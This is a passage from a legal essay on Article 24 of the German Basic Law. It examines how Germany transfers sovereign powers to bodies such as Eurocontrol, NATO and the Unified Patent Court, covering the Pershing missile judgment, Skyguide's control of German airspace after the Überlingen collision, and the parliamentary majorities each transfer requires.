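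The reply seems stronger than the criticism, at least where a body can use physical force. Direct effect on individuals remains the best evidence of a transfer, but there seems to be little reason to treat it as the only evidence.

The Federal Constitutional Court's one dissenting judge, Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz, accepted for the sake of argument that NATO could receive sovereign powers, though he noted that this was disputed. He objected mainly to how little the majority then required of parliament, and did not defend the older test. He did, however, raise a doubt about what kind of organisation NATO is. In peacetime its European commander only plans operations and does not command the forces that members have assigned to him. Mahrenholz regarded the bodies set up by the treaty as places for coordination between states. He also thought that the power to authorise the use of missiles could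 not be compared with the narrow, technical power to collect fees.

The Court has not openly returned to the question. Its 2022 definition again refers to outside law that takes direct effect, probably because that wording suits patents rather than because the Court was retreating from its 1984 decision. A decision of the European Patent Office affects an inventor directly, so the judges did not need to consider cases without direct effect.

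### Limiting a power without transferring it

In the missile case, the government argued that NATO was a system of collective security, so Germany's consent came under Article 24(2), which allows it to accept limitations on its sovereign powers. The Court said it did not need to decide this.

The relationship between the two paragraphs had long been controversial. König traces the dispute to 1952, when West Germans were arguing over rearmament. The plan then was for a European Defence Community, whose armed forces would have belonged to the Community rather than to the individual states. Mahrenholz contrasted it with NATO in his dissent, because the Community's treaty would have given its organs powers within the member states. That would have been a fairly clear transfer, but the French parliament stopped the project in 1954. The next year West Germany joined NATO, which was much harder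 to classify.

In *Chemical Weapons Storage* (1987), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints from people who lived near suspected American stores of poison gas. It cited Article 24(2), among other provisions, as evidence of a constitutional decision in favour of military defence. This suggested that NATO might fall under Article 24(2), but the Court did not explain what happens to a sovereign power under that paragraph.

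In 1993 the government approved the use of German forces in operations concerning Bosnia-Herzegovina and Somalia. The opposition Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, a party in the governing coalition, both challenged this. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994) allowed deployments outside NATO territory but required the Bundestag's approval, normally in advance.

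They also distinguished the two paragraphs of Article 24. To preserve peace, Germany may declare itself bound by the decisions of an international organisation. This restricts its sovereignty under Article 24(2) "without thereby transferring any sovereign powers". For example, if the organisation decides on an embargo that Germany must observe, a machine-tool exporter in Stuttgart is bound by a prohibition in German law and can contest it with a German authority. Germany has lost some of its freedom to choose, but it still governs the exporter.

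According to the Federal Constitutional Court, a system of collective security has rules for keeping the peace and its own organisation. Each member is legally bound to keep the peace and receives security in return. The system can be meant mainly to prevent war between its members or to protect them against outsiders, so a defensive alliance can also qualify if it is strictly committed to keeping the peace. With this definition, it was at least possible to bring NATO under Article 24(2).

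It is unclear how the 1994 decision affects the missile judgment. The two are compatible if one looks at who acts. In 1983 Germany allowed others to use weapons from its territory, while the duties at issue in 1994 were ones that Germany would carry out with its own soldiers. But in 1994 the Court also said that parliament's approval of membership allows German soldiers to take part in operations under the system's own military command, provided that the founding treaty envisaged this. A foreign general who directs German troops exercises a power that would otherwise be Germany's. That looks rather like a transfer, but the Court treated it as part of the consent to a restriction.

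Usage is still inconsistent. In their 2023 paper, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste set NATO aside as a special case of transferring sovereign powers under Article 24(2), although "transfer" is the term used in Article 24(1) and Article 24(2) refers to limiting sovereign powers. The problem does not arise for bodies that deal with patents or air traffic, because they are not systems of collective security and Article 24(2) does not apply to them.

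### From a recommendation to the use of weapons

It is easiest to see where the line now runs by putting the possible powers of an international body in order, beginning with the weakest:

- A recommendation transfers nothing. If an air traffic organisation advises Germany to close a route over the Alps, Germany can keep it open without breaking any obligation. An organisation that mostly makes recommendations may still hold a sovereign power in some other matter, as NATO did in 1984.
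- A binding duty on the state normally transfers nothing either. If the organisation can require Germany to close the route, Germany breaks the treaty by leaving it open, but airlines may go on using it until a German authority forbids them to. The 1994 judgment supports this for collective security. The case becomes doubtful if the decision leaves the German authority no discretion at all, so that it only passes on what others have settled. Under the direct-effect test this is still no transfer. Someone who relied on the wording of 1984 could argue that Germany no longer decides alone, although the power to act on the airlines would remain German. (Inspectors whom a treaty allows into a German factory are a separate difficulty, because they act on the spot without necessarily giving orders.)
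- An order to a pilot is the plainest case of a transfer. A Eurocontrol controller in Maastricht tells an aircraft over Hanover to change its altitude, and the pilot must comply without waiting for a German official.
- A compulsory charge on an airline is also a transfer, since the airline can neither refuse the service nor bargain over the price. This was less obvious before 1981 because Eurocontrol had to sue for its money. If the organisation only sold weather maps that airlines were free to buy elsewhere, its invoices would not involve any sovereign power.
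- A decision on the use of weapons from German soil can be a transfer even though nobody in Germany receives an order. This rests on the 1984 judgment alone and is the most contested of the five. If the same weapons stood in Germany but only the German government could authorise their use, their presence would not be a transfer.

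## Who can receive the powers: international bodies, foreign states and private firms

Article 24(1) names only intergovernmental institutions as recipients of sovereign powers, and the Basic Law does not define the term. Eurocontrol easily qualified. The missile dispute raised the harder question of whether Germany can transfer powers to a foreign state, and later plans for air traffic control raised the same question about companies.

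### The features of an intergovernmental institution

In Eurocontrol I the Federal Constitutional Court gave no general definition, but its remarks about Eurocontrol amount to one:

- States created the body by an act that is valid in international law, normally a treaty.
- The body has legal personality, so it can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Eurocontrol had this in relations between its members and also under German law, so it could rent an office or hire a programmer in Karlsruhe.
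- It has organs of its own, and they actually exercise its powers.
- It has not become "wholly detached" from its basis in international law.

The Court mentioned legal personality and organs when it classified Eurocontrol. It raised valid creation and detachment when it answered the airlines' argument that the charges were an exercise of German public authority. It replied that an international body can hardly ever act in Germany unless Germany takes part or at least tolerates it. If that made the body's authority German, almost no non-German public authority would be left.

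The invoices were Eurocontrol's own acts as long as the agreements behind them were valid between the states. This would have been true even if Germany had violated its own constitution in making the transfer, for example because the Bundestag had not passed a necessary statute.

The Court did not explain how a body becomes wholly detached from its treaty, but the word "wholly" suggests that ordinary mistakes are not enough. Eurocontrol would presumably still be acting as Eurocontrol if it applied the wrong tariff to a flight, but might not be if it started taxing airport hotels.

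The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Verfassungsmäßigkeit des Gesetzes zur Neuregelung der Flugsicherung* (2006) treats organisations founded by private parties as ineligible to receive sovereign powers under Article 24(1), however international they are. The International Air Transport Association, for example, is a trade association of airlines from all over the world, so Germany could not transfer such powers to it.

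### The American President as an organ of NATO

A foreign state is not an intergovernmental institution, and that distinction could have decided the missile case. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), the official English version of the decision, Article 24(1) would not have applied, "at least not directly", if Germany had transferred the power to the United States as such. The judges therefore needed a reason to treat the American President's decision to authorise a launch as a decision by NATO.

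The Court relied on the terms of Germany's consent. Germany had allowed the US President to decide on using the missiles only as an ally under the NATO treaties, subject to the agreed consultations and the alliance's joint doctrines for planning and operations. It had also consented to the missiles only as NATO weapons, for NATO's purposes. The Court reasoned that a president who decided within those terms was performing a special function for the alliance and could count as a "special organ of NATO", at least for the purposes of Article 24(1).

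Some facts supported this. The ministers' decision of December 1979 had referred to the long-range nuclear forces in Europe as NATO's. NATO's integrated staffs included the missiles in their operational plans, although American units looked after them. The Court did not think it important that NATO's Supreme Commander in Europe was subject to American orders. The judges added that "significant international law aspects" also pointed to NATO as a whole, but did not say what these were.

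This argument is weaker than the one about Eurocontrol, whose convention names its organs. On the majority's reading, NATO's most powerful organ was one that the North Atlantic Treaty does not provide for. The Court also conceded that the treaty does not expressly grant NATO the powers in question.

The attribution has some substance, however, because it depends on what the President does. If he had fired a Pershing from German soil for a purely American purpose, Germany's consent would not have covered the launch. The Greens objected that nothing would stop him in practice. The Court answered that any state might break a treaty, and that Germany could hardly conclude treaties if the Basic Law forbade it to run that risk. It left the government to judge whether the United States would keep to the terms. The test is who is entitled to decide and on what conditions, even if another state physically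 controls the weapons.

### Bodies that one member dominates

The same reasoning could apply to other organisations in which one state does most of the work. Suppose Sweden supplied all the staff and equipment for the Baltic radio office, and the treaty let a Swedish minister give orders to shipowners. If she had to consult the other members and could act only for the office's purposes, under jointly agreed rules, a German court could follow the 1984 judgment and treat her as an organ of the office. But if the treaty allowed the Swedish government to apply Swedish law to ships in Rostock, there would be no joint body to which the court could attribute its orders.

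The Court's reasons for accepting that Germany had no veto were closely tied to nuclear weapons. It cited the special role of the United States as the alliance's nuclear superpower and Germany's commitment to non-proliferation. Neither reason would apply to an organisation for patents or fisheries. A vote that Germany could sometimes lose would probably still be enough there, since an organisation with forty members could hardly work if every member had to agree to everything.

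The judges left open whether Germany may transfer powers to an organisation that excludes German influence completely or treats Germany worse than similar states. In their view NATO did neither. The United States had a privileged position, but it was not a "similar" state because it had by far the largest nuclear arsenal in the alliance. If the Netherlands had received a veto over missiles on Dutch soil but Germany had not received one over missiles on German soil, the Court would have had to deal with discrimination.

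The idea of a special organ also has limits. If Germany could turn any permission for a foreign government into a transfer to an institution by adding a consultation clause, the words "intergovernmental institution" would exclude almost nobody. The judgment relies heavily on NATO's council, integrated staffs and chain of command, which existed long before the Pershing missiles arrived. It gives much less support to an arrangement in which only the dominant state really functions.

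### Private firms and the source of their authority

States also give public powers to private parties. In German law this is called *Beleihung*, or entrusting, and the person or firm exercises the power under the state's supervision. For example, private engineers decide whether German cars are roadworthy.

In 2006 the government wanted to use this method for air traffic control. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr, Bau und Stadtentwicklung* (2006), the government's bill was meant to adapt German law to the Single European Sky, a set of European rules for organising airspace with less regard to national borders. It was also meant to let private investors buy shares in DFS, the federal air traffic control company, of which the Federation planned to keep 25.1 per cent. A new supervisory office would be able to entrust certified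 organisations, including foreign ones, with controlling particular areas.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages thought Article 24(1) could not serve as the legal basis for giving a company powers, because a company is not an intergovernmental institution. But they thought the article did not prohibit this either. Entrusting a company with powers is not a transfer, since under the bill the "source of law" would have remained German.

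The argument rests on the companies' close ties to the state under the bill. The supervisory office could give the companies instructions and enter their premises. If a company disobeyed, the office could do the work itself at the company's expense or impose a penalty of up to 500,000 euros. Anyone affected by a company's decision could challenge it through the usual German procedures, and the Federation would be liable for the company's mistakes.

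This seems right for a German company. A DFS controller who orders a pilot to descend is using a power that comes from a German statute, which the Bundestag can change, whereas Eurocontrol's authority comes from a treaty that Germany cannot change alone.

The argument is less convincing for a foreign company. The paper acknowledged that German officials can enforce their orders only on German territory, but concluded that the company did not need to have its seat there, partly because the office could demand the removal of unsuitable managers wherever the company was based. But if a manager in Zurich refused to leave, no German official could remove her. The office could withdraw the company's powers, but only if somebody else was ready to take over its air traffic control. Three years later, the government conceded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes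 (Artikel 87d)* (2009) that it could not integrate foreign organisations into the German administration in the same way as domestic ones.

The 2006 bill failed for a different reason. The Bundestag passed it on 7 April, but Federal President Horst Köhler refused to sign it. Article 87d of the Basic Law then required the Federation to run air traffic administration itself. In Köhler's view, only federal authorities or a company that was still part of the federal administration, as DFS was, could do this. The research service had considered federal ownership unnecessary as long as supervision was strong enough.

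In Eurocontrol I, the Federal Constitutional Court classed the work of air traffic controllers as sovereign. In the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2009), the legal affairs committee asked whether the law could stop treating controllers as "air police" and regard their work as a service, which would avoid the problem of transferring a sovereign power. European law already took this view of technical services such as navigation and surveillance. That makes sense for a company that maintains radar equipment, but it does not suit controllers, given the court's ruling.

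### Swiss controllers over southern Germany

Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control provider, is legally a company, though the Swiss state owns nearly all of it. It had long controlled part of the airspace over southern Germany from Zurich. Its legal basis was what the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, in their 2006 paper, call a "technical operating agreement", which falls well short of a treaty.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev flown by the Russian carrier Bashkirian Airlines from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a DHL cargo plane over Überlingen, on the German side of Lake Constance. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's passengers included 52 children going on a seaside holiday, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006).

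The German accident report of May 2004 found that the Skyguide controller had noticed too late that the aircraft were too close together. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012), a presentation by two Eurocontrol employees, adds that his instructions conflicted with those of the automatic collision avoidance system on board. Eleven of the accident report's 19 recommendations concerned weaknesses in Skyguide's organisation. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, three of them managers.

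Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany for 2.6 million euros, mainly for the lost aircraft, and for protection against claims by third parties such as the victims' families, according to AviationPros' *Germany to Pay Damages to Russian Airline for 2002 Collision*. On 27 July 2006 the regional court in Konstanz held Germany liable but did not yet set the amount. According to Simatupang's *State Responsibility over Safety and Security on Air Navigation of Civil Aviation*, the ruling also required Germany to indemnify the airline against the third-party claims.

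The Konstanz judges held that Germany had never effectively transferred the sovereign task of securing its airspace to Switzerland, so it could not refer the airline to Skyguide, as Business Recorder reported. Dempsey (2015), in lecture slides on the liability of air traffic control providers, explains in constitutional terms that Germany was still responsible for oversight because there had been no valid transfer.

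On this point the Konstanz ruling fits Eurocontrol I well, even though the Constitutional Court said there that a body's acts can be non-German even if Germany made the transfer unconstitutionally. That statement presupposes an act that is valid in international law. Eurocontrol had its convention and the agreements of 1970, but Skyguide had nothing comparable for its work over Germany, and Swiss public authority normally ends at the Swiss border. Skyguide therefore had no international authority over Germany that a German court could recognise. However, Konstanz was only a court of first instance, and the case was about compensation.

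Germany would have had to pay even if it had entrusted Skyguide properly, because the 2006 bill would also have made the Federation liable for the controllers' mistakes.

### The amendment of Article 87d

After the Konstanz ruling and Köhler's refusal, the government still needed foreign controllers. In its 2009 bill, it explained that, for practical and technical reasons, a neighbouring country often has to control aircraft over German territory near the border. It therefore proposed adding a sentence to Article 87d to allow foreign organisations authorised under European Community law to perform air traffic control as well. A federal statute would settle the details. Switzerland is not in the European Union but applies the EU's air traffic rules under an agreement, so Skyguide could qualify.

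Baden-Württemberg, the federal state that includes Überlingen, opposed the amendment. *Antrag des Landes Baden-Württemberg* (2009), its motion in the Bundesrat, argued that only an intergovernmental institution could perform such tasks across borders, unless Germany transferred them by treaty. According to the motion, Skyguide met neither condition and was not subject to German law, so the Bundesrat should reject the amendment. This was a strong criticism of the existing arrangement, but a strange reason to reject a constitutional change that would have made a better one possible.

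The Bundesrat did not follow the motion. Two days later it only asked the government to delete a clause under which federal administration of air traffic would give way to conflicting Community law. It considered the clause superfluous because Community law takes priority anyway. The final text omits the clause. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Änderungen des Grundgesetzes seit 1949* lists the amendment as the 56th to the Basic Law.

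Baden-Württemberg and the government both assumed that Germany could also give air traffic control to a foreign provider by treaty, without an intergovernmental institution. Neither explained how this fits with the missile judgment, in which the Constitutional Court doubted that Article 24(1) covers a foreign state. The motion cites Article 32, which only puts the Federation in charge of relations with other states. If a treaty gave Switzerland itself authority over German airspace, Germany would have to apply Article 24(1) by analogy, which the words "at least not directly" leave possible, or find another basis in the constitution.

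Intergovernmental status therefore makes a considerable practical difference. Article 24(1) allows Parliament to put Eurocontrol's controllers in charge of aircraft over Hanover by ordinary statute, even though this departs from the constitution's usual division of responsibilities. Before a Swiss company could do the same work over Lake Constance without a treaty, Parliament had to amend the Basic Law by two-thirds majorities.

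The amended Article 87d does not specify whose authority the Swiss controllers now exercise. The Bundestag bill described air traffic administration as still, in principle, a sovereign task of the Federation, and called for special rules on supervising foreign providers. This suggests that controllers in Zurich exercise German authority when they direct a pilot over Lake Constance, much as an entrusted company would. Controllers in Maastricht, by contrast, exercise Eurocontrol's authority, even over Hanover.

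## When parliament must pass a statute, and by what majority

Article 24(1) allows the Federation to transfer sovereign powers only "by a law". This requirement is simple to meet when Germany joins a new international body, because parliament's act of approval also transfers the powers. But the members often give the body more tasks later. In the airline case, the government had used two agreements and a ministerial order to let Eurocontrol collect charges for the lower airspace. The Constitutional Court had to decide how much parliament must approve and what the government may add on its own.

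### "By a law" and "on the basis of a law"

German public lawyers distinguish between a rule that parliament makes itself and a rule that a minister makes with parliament's permission. If the Bundestag passes a statute setting a motorway speed limit of 130 kilometres an hour, the limit exists "by a law". If the statute instead lets the transport minister set the limit, the limit exists "on the basis of a law". Article 80 permits the second method in domestic matters, as long as the statute specifies the content, purpose and scope of the minister's power.

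In Eurocontrol I, the Federal Constitutional Court held that a minister cannot consent to a transfer of sovereign powers in this way. The wording of Article 24(1) is "by a law", and the judges thought the distinction too well established to ignore. They also noted that Article 24(1), unlike Article 59(2), makes no exception for minor matters, so even a minor transfer needs a statute. Without one, German courts and officials must not treat the transfer as effective, even if it is valid between the states.

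The Court required a statute mainly because, in its view, a transfer amends the constitution in substance. In the English translation, the statute is necessary "if indeed" the Basic Law does not require a formal amendment, which sounds like a condition. The German text in *Der Beschluß des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 23. Juni 1981 zu Fragen des Rechtsschutzes* is closer to "given that". The judges meant that, since the government does not have to follow the amendment procedure, it must at least obtain a statute.

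The rule applies even in wartime. If an attack on Germany prevents the Bundestag from meeting, a small joint committee can legislate in its place, but Article 115e(2) forbids the committee from passing a statute under Article 24(1).

### What the first statute already covers

The Court then relaxed the strict rule considerably. It observed that states usually build up an international body gradually. The members sign further agreements, the body's organs take decisions, and sometimes the body acquires a power by starting to use one that it shares with its members. The Court held that such a step does not need its own statute if the founding treaty, which parliament has approved, already lays down the future course (the "integration programme") well enough. The original act of approval does not cover an essential change to the programme, so parliament has to vote again.

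The German standard is *bestimmbar* ("determinable"), which is a little weaker than "definitely" in the English translation. A treaty can apparently meet this standard without naming a later power, if a reader could work out from the text that such a power might follow.

The Court treated the need for a further statute as a matter of degree and declined to draw a general boundary. The more technical a new power is, and the more it merely helps the body do its existing work, the less likely it is to require a further statute.

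Suppose the Bundestag has approved the treaty on the Baltic radio office, which can order shipowners to install radios and fine those who refuse. If the member states later allow the office to charge 40 euros for the certificate that comes with each radio, the first statute probably covers the fee. If they allow it to detain ships in Rostock, parliament must vote again, because detention is a new kind of power, even if it would help enforce the radio rules. An order to install radar reflectors is harder to classify, and the answer would depend on whether the treaty mentioned only radios or also, say, "other safety equipment".

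### The lower-airspace charges

The agreements of 1970 gave Eurocontrol fairly little power. According to the German text of the order, the member states kept the power to decide whether airlines owed charges for the lower airspace. Eurocontrol only handled the billing, as it already did for the upper airspace.

The Federal Constitutional Court found a basis for this in Article 2(1) of the Eurocontrol convention, which allowed any member to ask the organisation to take over air traffic control in that member's lower airspace. The judges reasoned that this article already took account of the practical needs of running such a service, including the collection of charges. They called the new power a narrowly limited "technical and instrumental addition" to Eurocontrol's existing powers. The 1962 act of approval was therefore sufficient.

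As a second reason, the Court treated a clause that parliament had added to the Air Traffic Act in June 1970 as parliament's consent to the transfer. The clause let the minister bring in Eurocontrol as collector and apply its existing tariff to the lower airspace, and the government's explanatory memorandum showed that parliament had this particular transfer in mind. On this reading, the minister's order of 1971 transferred nothing and only made Eurocontrol's collection rules applicable in Germany from a certain date.

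Neither reason obviously fits the strict rule. The judges had just said that Article 24(1) does not distinguish between weighty and minor transfers, and a test based on how technical a power is seems to bring that distinction back. The best reply is that a transfer always requires a statute, but someone still has to interpret how far that statute reaches, and the Bundestag should not have to vote each time Eurocontrol changes the format of its invoices.

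This reply is weaker when the treaty does not mention the power at all. Article 2(1) covered controlling aircraft in the lower airspace, which Germany had not asked Eurocontrol to do, but it did not mention billing for work that German controllers continued to do. The Court even left open whether Germany would need a new statute if it did ask Eurocontrol to control its lower airspace. A step that the convention expressly provided for might therefore have needed another vote, even though the billing power, which it did not mention, needed none. That makes sense only if the smallness of the power mattered more than the text of the treaty.

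The second reason has the opposite weakness. The 1970 clause authorised a minister to act by order, as a statute does when something is to happen "on the basis of a law". Parliament also passed it eleven weeks before the governments signed the agreements. But the clause named the recipient, the power and the tariff, so parliament had considered whether Eurocontrol should collect this money and had agreed. This makes the result defensible. Unfortunately, the first reason, which is more flexible, mattered in later cases instead.

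### NATO's open-ended treaty

In 1984 the Federal Constitutional Court found that Germany had transferred to NATO the decision on using the American missiles, so it had to identify a statute that covered the transfer. It relied on two acts of 24 March 1955, one approving Germany's accession to the North Atlantic Treaty and the other approving a convention on the presence of foreign forces in Germany. Neither treaty expressly gave NATO the power to make that decision.

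The judges repeated what they had said about the integration programme in Eurocontrol I and added that how specific the founding treaty must be depends on the nature of its subject and on what is practicable between states. They did not repeat the sliding scale for technical powers, which would hardly have helped the government because a decision to launch nuclear missiles is not a technical addition.

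The Court inferred the programme from several provisions of the treaty. In the preamble, the members resolve to unite their efforts for collective defence. Under Article 3 they maintain and develop their capacity to resist an armed attack, separately and jointly, and under Article 9 a defence committee recommends measures for this purpose. The Court concluded that the treaty provided for allies to organise and integrate their defence step by step. It thought that the treaty had to use "relatively open provisions", because weapons, strategies and possible enemies keep changing, and a treaty that specified command structures and types of missile would soon be out of date.

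The Court also considered what the Bundestag knew in 1955. The documents before the Bundestag included a plan to place allied forces in Europe under NATO's Supreme Commander. The Bundestag also knew that there were nuclear weapons on German soil, and it attached no reservation about which weapons NATO might use.

The Greens argued that the Pershing II gave the alliance a new strategic dimension. The judges replied that even if this were true, it would not fundamentally change the programme, since NATO would still be a defensive alliance.

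The Greens also argued that such a grave decision belonged to parliament whatever the treaties provided. In domestic law, the Court holds that the legislature must take essential decisions itself. But it refused to extend that rule to foreign affairs, where it regarded Articles 24(1) and 59(2) as exhaustive on the matters they cover. The Bundestag could question the government, cut its budget or elect another Chancellor, but it could not demand a statute merely because the decision was grave. Under the two decisions, then, a power's technical character can weigh against requiring a new statute, but its gravity alone does not weigh in favor of one.

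### Mahrenholz's dissent

Judge Mahrenholz thought that the government had needed a statute. He complained that his colleagues cited the standard in Eurocontrol I and then abandoned it.

In his view, the majority was in effect saying that the parliament of 1955 had allowed the government, for an indefinite period, to let the United States station and use weapons in Germany on a scale the Americans would determine. This would include weapons nobody could have imagined in 1955. He argued that parliament had given no such permission, and that a statute giving it would itself have violated Article 24(1).

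He also denied that the North Atlantic Treaty contained an integration programme, as the Eurocontrol convention and the treaty founding the European Economic Community did. The provisions that the majority quoted, he argued, only served to make collective defence effective. NATO's integrated command rested on recommendations that its Council had adopted in 1950 and 1954. When the Bundestag approved the treaty, it had before it these recommendations and the plan to put allied forces under the Supreme Commander, but it did not vote on either. This is a strong point, because requiring a statute would mean little if parliament could meet the requirement by reading documents without voting on them.

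Mahrenholz objected to the appeal to practicability for a similar reason. Formal requirements exist to protect someone, in this case the legislature, and he thought judges should not relax them because they are inconvenient abroad. He added that vague permissions are more dangerous in foreign affairs than at home. Parliament can correct a badly drafted domestic statute, but trying to correct what the government has promised an ally strains relations with that ally. Yet the majority accepted a permission so vague that it would have failed even the Article 80 test for authorizing a minister to issue domestic orders.

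He then asked whether the open provisions, if they covered Pershing missiles, might next cover neutron bombs, and later a right for allied forces to cause severe destruction on German territory to stop an advancing enemy. As he read the majority opinion, the government would need a new statute only if it intended to launch an attack.

Mahrenholz thought that even if NATO had a programme, the Court should have examined whether the missiles seriously increased the risk of war. If they did, their deployment would extend the programme and parliament would have to consent. If the added risk was negligible, the old statutes might be enough. The majority had left such assessments to the government unless they were manifestly arbitrary. It is hard to see how judges could have measured the risk of nuclear war, and this is probably the weakest part of the dissent.

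Mahrenholz seems to be right about the precedent, however. He wrote that Eurocontrol I had loosened the link between a transfer and a formal act of parliament under narrow conditions, and that the new judgment began the "erosion" of the requirement. Eurocontrol I required that the later step be determinable from the treaty and stressed how narrow the added power was, whereas the majority in the new judgment accepted a general purpose and a very large power.

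The majority's point about rapid change is also less persuasive on the facts of this case. Almost four years passed between NATO's decision and the government's final consent, so parliament had plenty of time to consider a bill. Since the Bundestag approved the consent by resolution, it would very likely have passed a bill too. But a bill would also have gone to the Bundesrat, which had no part in the resolution.

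### A treaty that changes without amendment

In April 1999, during the air strikes over Kosovo, NATO's heads of state and government approved a new Strategic Concept in Washington. It provided for military operations in crises where no member had been attacked. The parliamentary group of the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, argued that the Concept amounted to a new treaty, which the government should have put before the Bundestag.

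The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the application on 22 November 2001. It accepted that crisis operations were an "important expansion of NATO's tasks" that the treaty had not implied. But it found that the Concept was not itself a treaty, because its language was general, it had no ratification clause, and it did not oblige any member to take part in an operation. The Concept also did not clearly contradict the treaty, so the judges did not infer that the members had meant to amend it.

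The judges then held that the government may develop a system of collective security without parliament's consent as long as it does not amend the treaty. The act of approval authorises it to do so within the integration programme. A breach of the treaty takes the government outside that programme, and violates the Bundestag's rights, only if it infringes the treaty's "essential structural decisions" or turns the alliance away from keeping the peace.

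The judges conceded that a treaty could change gradually in this way, but said the Bundestag could defend itself. It could call ministers to account and refuse funding. New members of the alliance and every deployment of German troops also needed its approval.

Paulus (2002), in *Quo vadis Democratic Control*, thought that the Court had probably reached the right result but was troubled by its reasoning. He borrowed the lawyer Georg Ress's phrase "treaty on wheels" for a treaty that moves away from what parliament approved. He read the judgment to mean that the Bundestag can stop the government from joining an organisation but can do little afterwards, so governments could broaden a treaty "beyond recognition". Modern organisations are particularly likely to change this way because their members often prefer informal understandings to formal amendments.

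Paulus also shows that the outcome had been far from certain. In the 1994 case on foreign deployments, the judges had split four to four on this question, with four wanting to require parliament's consent to substantial changes even if governments presented them as mere interpretations of the treaty. Two of those four, Jutta Limbach and Bertold Sommer, were still on the bench in 2001, but neither wrote a dissent. Six years later the issue returned in a dispute over ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnote to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 July 2007* (2007), the judges again found no violation of the Bundestag's rights.

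The Bundestag's vote on sending troops is the best answer to Paulus's criticism, and it works well for NATO because a strategy paper has little effect on Germany's part in a war if the Bundestag must still approve each mission. But this safeguard covers only the military. If a patent office, or an agency that kept revising technical standards for AI, slowly widened its own tasks, there would be no deployment for the Bundestag to vote on.

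The 2001 judgment also concerned Article 24(2) and relied heavily on the government's wide discretion in foreign and security policy. The judges remarked that the government also looks after Germany's rights in bodies under Article 24(1), which includes developing their treaties by consensus. They did not say that the looser standard applies when such a body acquires a new power over individuals. The reasons in Eurocontrol I for requiring a statute are strongest in that situation, so its stricter standard should still apply there.

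### Ordinary majority or two thirds

A transfer under Article 24(1) does not need the majority required for a constitutional amendment, even if it amends the constitution in substance. Article 24(1) itself allows parliament to alter the distribution of powers by ordinary statute. The Greens had invoked Article 79(1), but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1984 that the transfer at issue did not require a change to the constitution's text.

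Because Article 23 is stricter on the European Union, there are three cases:

| Transfer | Bundestag | Bundesrat |
|---|---|---|
| To a body outside the EU framework, under Article 24(1) | Majority of votes cast | Article 24(1) does not require its consent |
| Within the EU framework, without altering the content of the Basic Law | Majority of votes cast | Must consent |
| Within the EU framework, altering the content of the Basic Law | Two thirds of all members | Two thirds of all votes |

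It is hard to say which transfers belong in the second row. If every transfer amends the constitution in substance, as the judges wrote in 1981, the row is nearly empty. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 13 February 2020* (2020), most scholars hold that any EU transfer with direct legal consequences in Germany amends the constitution in this way. The 2020 order adds that the details of the debate had become almost impossible to survey.

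### The Unified Patent Court

That order concerned an ordinary international treaty, not an EU treaty. On 19 February 2013, 25 EU member states signed an agreement to set up a Unified Patent Court, which was to have exclusive jurisdiction over many patent disputes, including those over infringement and validity. The agreement belonged to a package whose core was a new patent with uniform effect, created by EU law.

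The Bundestag adopted the act of approval unanimously on 10 March 2017, with about 35 members present. Nobody asked for a quorum count, and the President of the Bundestag did not declare that the act had passed by a qualified majority. The act could not have received a two-thirds majority, which required about 420 of the Bundestag's roughly 630 members. Ingve Stjerna, a lawyer in Düsseldorf, brought a constitutional complaint.

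The Federal Constitutional Court held that Article 23(1) applies to a treaty that supplements the EU's integration programme or is otherwise closely tied to it. The court's press release, *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020), states that the act approving the agreement was void because it amended the constitution in substance without the necessary majority. The judges were divided five to three, according to EUCP's *German Federal Constitutional Court’s decision on the German ratification of the Agreement* (2020), a note on a university website about European civil procedure.

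The required majority therefore depends partly on how closely a treaty is connected with the European Union. The treaty under which the European Patent Office grants patents falls under Article 24(1), so an ordinary majority is enough. A court that hears disputes about those same patents needed a two-thirds majority because of its connection with the Union. Two ordinary statutes of 1955 had been enough for the decision on launching nuclear missiles. A new treaty on Eurocontrol might be a borderline case today, since the Union now regulates much of Europe's air traffic.

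The order also changed who can complain. The judges held that the right to vote in Article 38 entitles citizens to insist on the correct procedure when parliament transfers powers under Article 23, because Germany cannot easily take back a power once transferred. They added that if the procedure was defective, the transfer has no legal effect and everything the receiving body does under it exceeds that body's powers. A defective transfer to a patent court would have put every judgment affecting Germany in doubt.

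Nees (2022), in *Grenzen der Europäischen Integration*, is not convinced. He points out that international law has rules for ending treaties, which the judges did not discuss, and that a state regains its powers when it leaves a treaty. Eurocontrol's history gives some support to both sides, since Germany recovered control of its upper airspace around Karlsruhe, but through a protocol that all the members had to sign.

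Nees also doubts that the new right can be confined to Article 23. If citizens may complain because a void statute cannot justify a transfer, they should logically be able to complain about any formal defect that makes such a statute void. A voter could then presumably also object that the government had given a body like Eurocontrol a new power without the statute required by Article 24(1). In the missile case, only an organ of the state or a parliamentary group could raise that objection on parliament's behalf.

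He adds that parliament can repair such a defect by voting again, and it did. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 23 June 2021* (2021), the Bundestag passed a new act of approval on 26 November 2020 and the Bundesrat followed on 18 December. Stjerna and others challenged this act too, but the Constitutional Court refused to stop it, and the Unified Patent Court opened in June 2023.

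## Whether German courts can review the body's acts

Article 19(4) of the Basic Law gives people access to a court when "public authority" violates their rights. The firms in Eurocontrol I relied on it to demand that a German court hear their dispute over Eurocontrol's invoices, but the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1981 that Article 19(4) did not apply. The Court later allowed limited direct complaints against international bodies, then ruled them out again in 2022.

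### The argument of 1981

In Eurocontrol I, the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned as follows:

1. The Basic Law in principle governs only the state power that it sets up itself. "Public authority" in Article 19(4) therefore means German public authority.
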